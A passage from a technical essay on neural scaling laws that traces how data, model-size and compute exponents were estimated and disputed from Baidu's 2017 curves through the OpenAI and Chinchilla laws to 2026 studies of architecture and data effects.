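An unnoticed floor throws the forecast off by more than either. With the floor of 2 nats assumed earlier, the curve reaches 2.48 nats only at about 4.6 trillion words, nearly 60 times the original forecast. If the floor is 2.48 nats or higher, the curve never reaches 2.48, however much text is added.

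Forecasts of the loss at a given amount of text depend much less on the choice of curve than forecasts of the text needed to reach a given loss. With a hundred times the text, or about 77 billion words, the predicted loss is 2.49 nats with an exponent of 0.066, 2.37 with an exponent of 0.076, and 2.80 on the curve with a floor. These losses differ by less than 20%, while the predicted amounts of text differ by a factor of about 100. Hestness and colleagues could therefore have forecast the loss at 77 billion words fairly accurately, but they had much weaker grounds for saying how many words a perplexity of 12 would require.

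## 2019 to 2022: formulas joining data, model size and compute

The Baidu team's 2017 curves give the error for each amount of data only at the best-performing model size. To predict the error of a network half that size, or to decide whether extra computing power should go to more parameters or more text, a team needs a single formula for error in terms of both data and model size, and a count of the computation each combination requires. Three groups supplied these between 2019 and 2022. They confirmed much of what Baidu had found, but gave very different answers on how fast a network should grow with its training data.

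### One formula for data and size

Rosenfeld and colleagues worked with six image collections and three bodies of text. On each, they trained networks of several sizes on several amounts of data, 42 to 49 combinations in all. When only the network or only the data grew, the error fell along a power law and then levelled off at a height set by the other. A simple formula with this property is

s = a·m^(−β) + b·N^(−γ) + c

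where m is the amount of data, N is the number of parameters, and γ is the exponent for parameters as β is for data. This formula fails for very small networks and data sets, which do no better than guessing, so the team added a bridge:

error = e₀·s/√(s² + η²)

Here e₀ is the error of a random guess. When s is much larger than η, the formula gives e₀. When s is much smaller, the error is proportional to s and follows the power laws. The team chose this way of connecting the two cases for convenience and had no theoretical reason for it.

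They then used the formula to predict the errors of larger runs from smaller ones. The full ImageNet experiment had 1.2 million pictures and a ResNet with 25.5 million parameters. They fitted the constants to runs with at most 1/16 of the parameters and 1/8 of the pictures. The predictions for the larger runs were off by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. For a Transformer trained on up to 100 million words of Wikipedia, the average was 0.5% and the standard deviation 1.7%. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in these averages, so the standard deviation is a better guide to how far off a single forecast may be. Forecasts were poor on some small image collections, where the smallest runs performed little better than guessing.

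The fitted constants for ImageNet imply that the error can't fall below about 19%, however large the network and dataset are. Zhai and colleagues later reached about 9.5% with a different architecture and far more images. The 19% limit is therefore specific to one family of networks trained with one set of settings.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also took a first step towards including compute. For a fixed number of passes through the data, training computation is proportional to N·m. The cheapest way to reach a given error is then to let the parameters grow as

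N ∝ m^(β/γ)

They left this ratio as a formula, but their fitted exponents give about 1.2 for ImageNet and 1.3 for the Wikipedia text, so the network should grow somewhat faster than the data. The same calculation gives 2.4 and 4.6 for two smaller text collections, so fits to small experiments hardly determine the ratio.

### OpenAI's three laws

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in January 2020. The group included Dario Amodei, who had worked on Deep Speech 2. They trained Transformers on web text and fitted a pure power law for each of data, model size and compute, which applied when the other two did not limit performance.

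| Limiting quantity | Loss, in nats per token | Range | Drop from 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8·10¹³/N)^0.076 | 768 to 1.5 billion | 16% |
| Tokens of text, m | (5.4·10¹³/m)^0.095 | 22 million to 23 billion | 20% |
| Compute, C | (3.1·10⁸/C)^0.050 | eight powers of ten | 11% |

N is the number of model parameters, excluding those in the word-embedding tables. C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64·10¹⁹ operations. None of the three laws includes a minimum loss above zero. The team saw no levelling off at the upper end of the range they tested, though they knew the loss had to level off eventually because text is partly unpredictable.

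They joined parameters and data in one formula:

loss = [(N₀/N)^0.74 + m₀/m]^0.103

with N₀ = 6.4·10¹³ and m₀ = 1.8·10¹³. It fitted well except on the smallest data set, about 20 million tokens. The harm from too little data depends on the ratio of N^0.74 to m, so a network eight times as large needs about five times the text to avoid extra overfitting. For a billion parameters, the team's rule of thumb gives about 23 billion tokens.

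Their advice on compute was more influential. Training a Transformer takes about six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6·N·m

With C fixed, doubling the network halves the text it can train on. For each budget, Kaplan and colleagues looked for the model size with the lowest loss and found

N ∝ C^0.73 and m ∝ C^0.27

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that when compute grows tenfold, the number of parameters should grow by a factor of 5.4 but the amount of training text by only 1.9. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. They recommended training very large networks and stopping early, when the loss is still about 10% above its eventual value. They estimated that this takes 2.7 times the parameters but 65% less compute to reach the same loss as a smaller network trained to within 2% of its final loss.

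Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet all three trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" called the Baidu work perhaps the closest to its own, but noted that Baidu had found data must grow faster than the network, whereas OpenAI found that it could grow more slowly.

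Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out an apparent contradiction in their results. Avoiding overfitting requires data to grow with model size as N^0.74, which is C^0.54 if model size grows with compute as C^0.73. But the amount of text they recommended grows only as C^0.27, so at some scale the law for compute predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. They estimated that this happens at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that it might mark the point where Transformers have learned all they can from text.

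### DeepMind's equal growth

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked the same question about compute and got another answer. At DeepMind, they trained over 400 Transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

- They took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute and noted the size of that network. This gave N ∝ C^0.50.
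- They fixed nine budgets and trained networks of many sizes on each. Loss plotted against size forms a valley, and they located its lowest point with a parabola. This gave N ∝ C^0.49.
- They fitted a formula to all the final losses, which gave N ∝ C^0.46.

The formula has the same form as the sum s in Rosenfeld and colleagues' work:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/m^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, the second is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from all three methods that parameters and text should grow in about equal proportion.

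The formula was the odd one out, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that it calls for about 70 tokens per parameter at large scale, while the other two methods give about 20. Working at the research institute Epoch AI, they recovered the losses of some 240 runs from the colours of the dots in a published plot and fitted the formula again:

loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/m^0.366

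This version gives N ∝ C^0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as the DeepMind team confirmed. Rounding also introduced error, since printing an exponent of 0.2849 as 0.28 changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The published uncertainty was also far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval as narrow as 0.454 to 0.455 would require about 600,000 training runs.

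DeepMind tested its conclusion by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text, using about the same compute. The refitted formula shows why the two models' performance should differ.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Cost of limited size | 0.05 nats | 0.08 nats |
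| Cost of limited text | 0.13 nats | 0.08 nats |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 nats | 1.97 nats |

The difference in predicted loss is small, but by the same formula a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* derives a general expression for this saving.

Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also beat Gopher on nearly every other test. However, Chinchilla also used a slightly different optimizer, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale. In a smaller test with 10²¹ operations, a network of 2.8 billion parameters also reached a lower loss than one of 4.7 billion, the size that OpenAI's rule recommends.

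### How model size should grow with data

OpenAI and DeepMind related both quantities to compute, while Baidu related model size directly to data. If N ∝ C^a and m ∝ C^(1−a), eliminating C gives

N ∝ m^(a/(1−a))

so all the results can take the form that Baidu used, parameters ∝ m^(β_p).

| Study | What the chosen size achieves | β_p | Parameters for 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2017 | Lowest error on a fixed data set, with little regularization | 0.57 to 0.92 | 4 to 8 times |
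| OpenAI, 2020 | No extra overfitting | 1.35 | 22 times |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Lowest loss for fixed compute | 2.7 | 500 times |
| DeepMind, 2022 | Lowest loss for fixed compute | 0.85 to 1.0 | 7 to 10 times |
| DeepMind's formula, refitted in 2024 | Lowest loss for fixed compute | 1.05 | 11 times |

Only the results for fixed compute are directly comparable. Hestness and colleagues started with a fixed data set and chose a network without considering computation.

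OpenAI's exponent of 1.35 comes from networks trained with dropout until the loss on held-out text stopped falling. Under these conditions, the joint formula never predicts a worse result for a larger network, so a fixed data set has no best network size in Baidu's sense. The exponent describes how large a network can become before a shortage of text wastes a noticeable part of its capacity. It also depends on the training settings, because Kaplan and colleagues did not tune dropout for each network size and amount of data.

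A fixed compute budget can train a large network on a little text or a small one on a lot. Neither has to reuse text, so overfitting hardly matters. This tradeoff also explains how β_p can exceed 1, which Hestness and colleagues had thought implausible because one could then just store the data. Their objection makes sense if the goal is to find the smallest network that can fit a data set, but it doesn't apply when training of a large network is stopped early to save computation.

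The different questions therefore explain much of the gap between Baidu's study and the later ones, but they can't explain the gap between 2.7 and 1.

### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from OpenAI's results to how OpenAI had scheduled the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warmup and then lower it gradually until training ends. OpenAI had used the same schedule for all its runs, and it was long enough for 131 billion tokens. After only a few billion tokens, the adjustments were still large, so the network's loss was higher than it would have been at the end of a shorter schedule. DeepMind matched the schedule to the length of each run.

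In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first recreated OpenAI's set-up with a newer Transformer, then corrected one feature after another. The table shows their results on one web-text dataset.

| Change | a, where N ∝ C^a | β_p |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's set-up | 0.84 | 5.1 |
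| Count the last layer's computation | 0.71 | 2.4 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Match the schedule to each run | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The series starts above 0.73 because OpenAI had itself measured 0.88 and then corrected for its batch size.

OpenAI did not count the computation in the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. This omission lowers the estimated computation by about 10% for the larger networks but by about 90% for the smallest, which distorts the trend. The warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every network, so small networks trained on more text than they needed. This made the amount of text seem to grow slowly with compute. The fixed batch size of about half a million tokens also gave the small networks only a few hundred weight updates in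 total.

DeepMind had proposed the learning-rate schedule as the cause, but matching the schedule to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03. The final step reproduced DeepMind's result without gradually lowering the learning rate. Lowering the rate reduces the loss but hardly changes the best split between model size and the amount of training text.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They used DeepMind's formula to predict the losses of networks of OpenAI's sizes, and counted parameters and computation as OpenAI did, without the word tables. This gave an exponent a between 0.74 and 0.78, though the formula implies about 0.5. As a check, they trained five tiny networks, which gave 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the word tables.

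The word tables had already made networks hard to compare in 2015 and 2016, when they held most of a network's parameters. OpenAI left them out of its parameter counts because the trend of loss against size was cleaner without them. That may be better for comparing networks of different shapes, but it leads to the wrong division of a compute budget between model size and data. In DeepMind's designs, the tables hold half the parameters in a network of about 20 million and a negligible share in one of many billions.

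Pearce and Song consider the counting the main cause, while Porian and colleagues found that the warmup and the tuning also contributed a good deal. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence because their experiments were much larger and changed one feature at a time, although their largest network had only 901 million parameters.

Equal growth also removes the contradiction that OpenAI had found. If N grows as C^0.5, OpenAI's rule against overfitting requires data to grow only as C^0.37, while the recommended amount of text grows as C^0.5. The crossing at a trillion parameters probably resulted from the experimental set-up and not from a limit on what Transformers can learn from text.

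### The rule since 2024

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how sensitive DeepMind's result is to disturbances in the analysis and confirmed the original guidance. Barkeshli and colleagues found, however, that DeepMind's formula fits its own runs relatively poorly. A neural network fit them better but led to nearly the same division of compute. *Skaling* (2026) uses the same kind of exponents as DeepMind's formula but combines model size and data the way OpenAI's formula does. It had lower prediction errors than DeepMind's formula in most of the paper's tests.

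*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes systematic biases in the method of fitting parabolas, and also collects published exponents. Those from the Chinese company DeepSeek correspond to a β_p of 0.82, 1.10 or 1.37, depending on the training text. DeepSeek attributed the differences to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got a value close to 1 on the collection where DeepSeek had found 1.37, and suspect that DeepSeek had repeated some of its data. "About 1" is therefore a fair summary for web text, but the second decimal place is unreliable.

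The choice of test runs also affects the fit. If every run has 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data always increase together, so a fit can barely separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) analyses this problem for several formulas, including OpenAI's.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the compute used in training but doesn't count the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is lower for a small network. In 2024, Porian and colleagues described training medium-sized models on more tokens than the rule gives as increasingly common. Llama 3.2 1B, released the same year, was trained on up to about 7,500 tokens per parameter.

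### What remained of the 2017 results

The power law in the amount of data still held after the move from recurrent networks to Transformers, and for language its exponent remained small. OpenAI's data exponent of 0.095 is nearly the same as Baidu's 0.094 for characters and somewhat above its 0.066 for words. DeepMind's exponents are much larger, but they describe only the part of the loss above the floor. For compute, DeepMind's formula has an exponent of about 0.15 to 0.18, compared with OpenAI's 0.05. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that a power law without a floor, fitted to DeepMind's data, also gives about 0.05.

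Later experiments also supported Baidu's advice to treat a departure from the curve as a sign of bad settings. Porian and colleagues found that a power law with a floor predicted the loss of larger runs well only after they had tuned the settings for each model size.

Baidu's researchers had started from a data set and then worked out how much compute they would need. OpenAI and DeepMind took a new approach, starting from a given amount of compute and choosing both the model size and the amount of text to fit it.

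## 2020 to 2026: whether slopes can change, and why they are shallow

Hestness and colleagues concluded in 2017 that a better architecture lowers the learning curve without steepening it, but they had compared only two or three designs per task. Later researchers tested more designs over wider ranges and found that most changes barely affected the slope. A few altered it, most clearly the move from LSTMs to Transformers.

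### One slope for several translation systems

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained English-to-German translators on 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs, a thousandfold range. They fitted each learning curve with

loss = α·(1/m + C)^p

where m is the number of sentence pairs in millions and C reflects the network's limited capacity. With little data, 1/m is much larger than C and the formula becomes the power law α·m^(−p), so p is the data exponent β. With a lot of data, the loss levels off at α·C^p, and only a larger network can lower it.

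They compared three networks of about 300 million parameters. The first was the standard Transformer, which has an encoder that reads the sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. The second was a Transformer with only a decoder, and the third combined a Transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder. An exponent of 0.285 fitted all three. The last column is calculated from the fitted constants.

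| Network | α | C | Loss with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 1.969 | 0.057 | 0.87 |
| Decoder only | 1.817 | 0.110 | 0.97 |
| LSTM decoder | 2.011 | 0.078 | 0.97 |

When data is the limiting factor, the LSTM hybrid's loss is 2% higher than the standard Transformer's. A team could close this gap at any target loss by training the hybrid on 1.08 times as much data, calculated as (2.011/1.969)^(1/0.285).

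Random noise in the training text did not change the slope either. The team replaced characters, deleted words and mismatched sentences, and the same exponent, 0.296, fitted both the clean and the noisy data. But noise in the German sentences raised C fivefold, so the loss levelled off at about 2.0 instead of 0.9, and more data of the same kind could not make up for that.

Only one change clearly altered the exponent. It fell from 0.271 to 0.198 when the English sentences were machine translations of the German ones. Ten times the data then cuts the loss by 37% instead of 46%. A translation system repeats the same mistakes, so they don't average out over many examples as random errors can. This result fits the Baidu claim, since the slope changed with the data and not with the network.

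The test has two weaknesses. Bansal and colleagues fitted one exponent to each group of curves, so differences in α and C could have hidden a modest difference in slope. The hybrid was also half Transformer, so it was only a limited test of what an LSTM can do.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger test by comparing Transformers with xLSTM, a modern recurrent network that replaces attention with an updated form of LSTM memory. The researchers did 672 training runs, with models of up to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion training tokens. They grouped some runs by the number of tokens per parameter and fitted a power law of loss against compute to each group. The exponents were 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for Transformers. xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute. Some of the researchers had developed xLSTM, and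 the team based the training recipe for both designs on the xLSTM recipe. This may have exaggerated xLSTM's lead, but it does not obviously explain why the slopes are so similar.

### LSTMs against Transformers

The older LSTM falls further behind Transformers as scale grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) pointed to a likely reason. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but did worse on later tokens, where a model has more preceding text to use.

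Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, compared the slopes of LSTMs and Transformers on speech. At Amazon, they trained both on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next moments of sound. The error of both approached the same floor. The error above that floor fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers, so halving it took 64 times the compute for LSTMs and 34 times for Transformers. LSTMs did better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected Transformers to overtake them as the networks grew.

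In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and others at MIT made the same comparison for text. They trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million on web pages, tuned the learning rate for each design, and subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats before fitting.

| Design | Compute exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with components from around 2017 | 0.089 |
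| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

The modern Transformer's curve is almost 40% steeper than the LSTM's. Four later improvements to the Transformer, including a new activation function and a new way of encoding word positions, together changed the slope by only about 4%. Switching from SGD to the Adam optimizer also made little difference to the slope, as Baidu had found for recurrent networks.

When slopes differ, the advantage of the better design grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. The MIT team extended the lines to 2023 levels of training compute and estimated that moving to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

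That estimate is an extrapolation to tens of thousands of times more compute than the largest runs used. When the MIT team made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, its estimate of the total gain from all the innovations it considered, originally 3,360-fold, ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because its training method passed corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer learned from 128 at once. The team noted that few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs and that better settings might narrow the gap.

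These results don't directly contradict those on translation, because they concern a different exponent. Bansal and colleagues measured how loss falls with data, and the two LSTM studies measured how it falls with compute. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula, β is the exponent for data and γ the exponent for parameters. If a team always divides its compute between data and parameters in the best way, the error above the floor falls with compute with an exponent of

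β·γ/(β + γ)

With β = 0.28 and γ = 0.34, the compute exponent is 0.154. An architecture that makes poorer use of extra parameters might have the same β but a γ of 0.20, which would give a compute exponent of 0.117. Baidu's claim about learning curves could therefore be right even though architecture changes the slope against compute, which is the slope a company with a fixed computing budget needs to know.

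### When the ranking changes with size

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten kinds of network at up to five sizes each, all trained for the same number of steps on web text. The table gives the loss of five of them. The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search over designs. The mixture of softmaxes is a Transformer with a more flexible output layer. The convolutional network looks only at nearby words, and the Performer approximates attention to save computation.

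| Size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Mixture of softmaxes | Convolutional | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.37 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 1.98 | 2.10 | 2.44 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.95 | 2.23 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 1.76 | 2.16 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 1.75 | not tested |

The mixture of softmaxes stayed 2% to 4% below the Transformer at every size, much as the Baidu claim predicts, although its largest version also used more computation. As size increased, the Evolved Transformer went from 1% ahead of the Transformer to 4% behind, and the convolutional network went from 1% behind to 17% behind. The convolutional network's last increase in size lowered its loss very slightly, but its average score on a set of language-understanding tests fell from 76.8 to 73.3.

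Tay and colleagues concluded that designs close to the ordinary Transformer tend to scale like it, and that larger departures change the slope. But they trained large and small networks equally long and did not search for each design's best settings, so some of the differences may come from tuning.

### Changes of a few per cent

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, took more care over tuning. For each of several designs, they chose the learning rate, the ratio of tokens to parameters and other settings separately, then trained a series of models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. Their best design starts as a shallower network, and partway through training they copy its middle layers to make it deeper.

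An ordinary Transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to match this design at the small end of the range and 1.55 times as much at the large end. For a simpler change, which rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back an earlier signal, the advantage grew from 1.12 to 1.25. Making the ordinary Transformer deeper gave a steady advantage of about 1.08, so it changed only the height of the curve.

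An advantage that grows from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold range implies a slope only about 4% steeper. The Baidu team could hardly have detected this in its experiments, since it described two word models' curves as parallel although their exponents differed by 6%. The effect of the steeper slope grows over many more factors of ten, and Chen and colleagues project a 2.7-fold saving at 10²⁵ operations.

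To check the forecast for the growing design, they trained a model of 7.4 billion parameters with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. They did not train an ordinary Transformer of that size, so the estimated advantage of 1.8 at that scale depends on extrapolating the ordinary Transformer's curve.

Architecture may matter more in other fields. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), an overview of such studies, cites work on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Building the symmetries of physical space into these networks changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute.

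### Choosing a design from small experiments

If all designs had the same slope, a team could compare them once at a small size and trust the ranking at larger sizes. With Droppo and Elibol's speech networks, that comparison would have favored the LSTM, which is the worse choice at large sizes if the trends continue. On the MIT team's text, it would have favored the Transformer but greatly understated its advantage, because the saving grew from eightfold at one loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

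A safer method is to train each design at several sizes and calculate, at each size, how many times as much compute the old design needs to match the new one. If the ratio is constant, the new design lowers the curve, and if the ratio rises with size, the new design makes the curve steeper. Each design needs its settings tuned separately. When Chen and colleagues trained the network with the rescaled signal using the ordinary Transformer's settings, its advantage in slope disappeared.

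This takes more compute than a single comparison, and it still misses some cases. The MIT team points out that a design might do worse than its rivals at every size a laboratory can afford to test and overtake them only at larger sizes, so researchers would reject it after small experiments. But for small modifications of a Transformer, most of the evidence supports using a single comparison, because the slopes differ by a few per cent at most and a clear lead will last through a large increase in size.

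### How a floor changes the exponent

Comparisons of slopes also depend on whether the researchers subtracted a floor. DeepMind's formula, as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, predicts a loss of 1.82 + 2085/m^0.366 for a very large network, where m is the number of training tokens. The last column of the table gives the exponent a pure power law would need to fit each row and the one before it.

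| Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor | Exponent without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.88 | 1.06 | |
| 10 billion | 2.28 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 100 billion | 2.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 trillion | 1.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.366 throughout. A pure power law fitted to the first two rows has an exponent of 0.10, close to the 0.095 that OpenAI published in 2020. That fit predicts a loss of 1.42 at a trillion tokens, well below the floor. The small exponents for language therefore partly reflect the unpredictability of text, and the loss above the floor falls more steeply than a pure power law suggests.

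It is uncertain how much more steeply the loss above the floor falls, because nobody can observe the floor directly. Published estimates for web text run from about 1.7 to 2.0 nats per token. With the first two losses in the table, a floor of 1.68 gives an exponent of 0.30 and a floor of 2.01 gives 0.51. The choice of floor mattered less for the small models in the MIT study, since their losses were far above any of these values.

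A floor also complicates the Baidu claim. Suppose an improved design lowers the total loss by 5% at every scale, so that the two curves are parallel when no floor is subtracted. If the floor is 1.8, a drop from 3.00 to 2.85 removes one eighth of the loss above it, and a drop from 2.00 to 1.90 removes half. The improved design therefore has the steeper curve above the floor, so two curves that are parallel in total loss cannot also be parallel above a shared floor. The gain also cannot stay at 5% all the way down to the floor. The similar exponents of xLSTM and the Transformer come from fits without a floor, so they do not establish that the two designs have equal slopes above a floor.

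### Choosing the training data

All these curves are for examples drawn at random from the same source. Many of these examples add little to what the network has already learned. In the earlier example, a learner has to find a hidden cut-off between "low" and "high" numbers. After 1,000 examples, only the largest "low" number and the smallest "high" one matter, and the learner could discard the other 998 without losing any accuracy.

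Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, developed this idea into a theory of data pruning, which ranks training examples and keeps only the most useful. They showed that with a good enough ranking, error could in principle fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. In experiments with image networks on three standard datasets, including ImageNet, error fell faster than a power law. They then compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet and developed one that takes little compute, needs no labels and performed about as well as the best methods that use labels.

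The horizontal axis of such a curve counts only the examples kept. Someone still has to collect and rank the larger pool, so the method saves training time more than it saves data. The gains are also hard to sustain, because a team has to keep a smaller and smaller share of a growing pool for error to keep falling faster than the power law. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods based on scoring each example generally fail when they keep 30% or less of the data, the point at which performance dropped sharply in its experiments.

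Filtering translation data lowered the curve without changing its slope. Bansal and colleagues started with about 750 million sentence pairs from the web, and one filter kept about 300 million of them. An exponent of 0.278 fitted both the filtered and the unfiltered data. The fitted constants imply that, when data was the limit, each filtered pair was equivalent to about 1.8 unfiltered pairs. Because the filter kept only 40% of the pairs, the filtered set was equivalent to about 70% of the original. Filtering therefore helps a team that can train on only a fixed number of pairs, but it can hurt one that is short of text and has computing power to spare.

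### Why exponents are small: many dimensions

Classical theory predicted exponents of 0.5 or more for learners with a limited number of unknowns to estimate. Newer theories, including one based on geometry, assume there is always more to learn.

Picture each input as a point in space, and a learner that answers a new question by looking up the nearest training example. If the points lie on a line, ten times as many examples make the gaps between them ten times smaller. In a plane, the gaps shrink only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, because the points have to cover an area. In d dimensions,

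typical distance to the nearest example ∝ m^(−1/d)

If the error is proportional to this distance, β is 1/d. A learner that draws a smooth surface through several nearby points can do better, with an error proportional to the square of the distance and a β of 2/d. A β of 0.1 would then correspond to 10 dimensions in the first case and 20 in the second. The dimensions that matter are the independent ways in which real photographs vary, which are far fewer than the many thousands of pixels in a photograph.

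Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan linked scaling exponents to this intrinsic dimension in 2020. Their theory explains why changing the network often leaves the slope unchanged, since the dimension is mainly a property of the data. Bansal and colleagues suggested that this might explain their results. But the intrinsic dimension of text is hard to define and even harder to measure, so it is easier to use the theory to explain why exponents are small than to predict a particular exponent.

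### A long tail of rare patterns

Another explanation treats a task as a long list of separate patterns, such as facts, idioms or rules of grammar. Some are common, but most are rare. Suppose the k-th most common pattern appears with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+s)), where s is a small positive number, and a network learns a pattern once it has seen it a few times.

After m examples, the network has learned the patterns whose frequency is above roughly 1/m. Their number grows as

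patterns learned ∝ m^(1/(1+s))

The remaining error comes from all the rarer patterns. Their combined frequency falls as (patterns learned)^(−s), so

error ∝ m^(−s/(1+s))

If s is 0.1, β is about 0.09. Ten times the data then lets the network learn eight times as many patterns, but the additional ones are so rare that the error falls by only 19%. If s is 1, rare patterns make up less of the task, and β is 0.5.

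Banko and Brill's grammar experiments fit this explanation, since most of the mistakes that remained after training on a billion words came from words missing from the training text. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) describe such explanations, which trace power laws in the error to power laws in the data, as the mainstream view.

However, power laws in the data may not be necessary. Barkeshli and colleagues trained Transformers on random walks on graphs, artificial data without power laws, and the loss still followed power laws. They suggest that power laws might develop inside the network during training. They also raise the possibility that perfect tuning at every size would remove the power law in model size, because small networks often fail to learn what they could represent.

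### Predicting the exponent from text

To test such a theory, researchers have to measure a property of the data and use it to calculate the exponent before they see the learning curve. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

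Their argument concerns how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The choice of a word is related to words many places earlier, but the link weakens with distance. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the strength of the link between tokens n places apart and found that it falls roughly as n^(−b). In a sample of m tokens, random coincidences produce apparent links with a strength of about 1/√m. A model can learn from a real link only if it is stronger than these, so the useful distance grows as

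n ∝ m^(1/(2b))

They then measured how much each extra token of context helps. With n earlier tokens to go on, the lowest possible loss falls towards its limit as n^(−g). Putting the two together gives

loss above the floor ∝ m^(−g/(2b))

so the data exponent is g/(2b). The formula assumes that a network quickly learns to make good use of the tokens within its useful distance, which deep networks seem to do. Cagnetta and colleagues expect n-gram models and shallow networks to fail at this and to have lower exponents, which would agree with how early the n-gram models of the 2010s levelled off.

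| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| b, weakening of links with distance | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| g, benefit of longer context | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They checked the predictions by training Transformers on growing portions of each collection. On WikiText, the range of exponents that fit the measured losses overlapped the predicted range even when they used all eight points of the curve. On TinyStories, the ranges overlapped for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points. The theory also predicts how losses at different context lengths are related, and these losses fell close to a single curve after rescaling with b and g.

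This is the closest any of these studies has come to deriving a language exponent from text, but the prediction still depends partly on neural networks. The team estimated g from the losses of trained models because counting every long sequence of words is impossible. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that g is a property of the text. On WikiText, the links weaken at different rates over short and long distances, and the team used the short-distance rate. The team's largest data sets let models use only a few tens of tokens of context, and the team left open whether the formula holds for trillions of tokens and contexts of 100,000.

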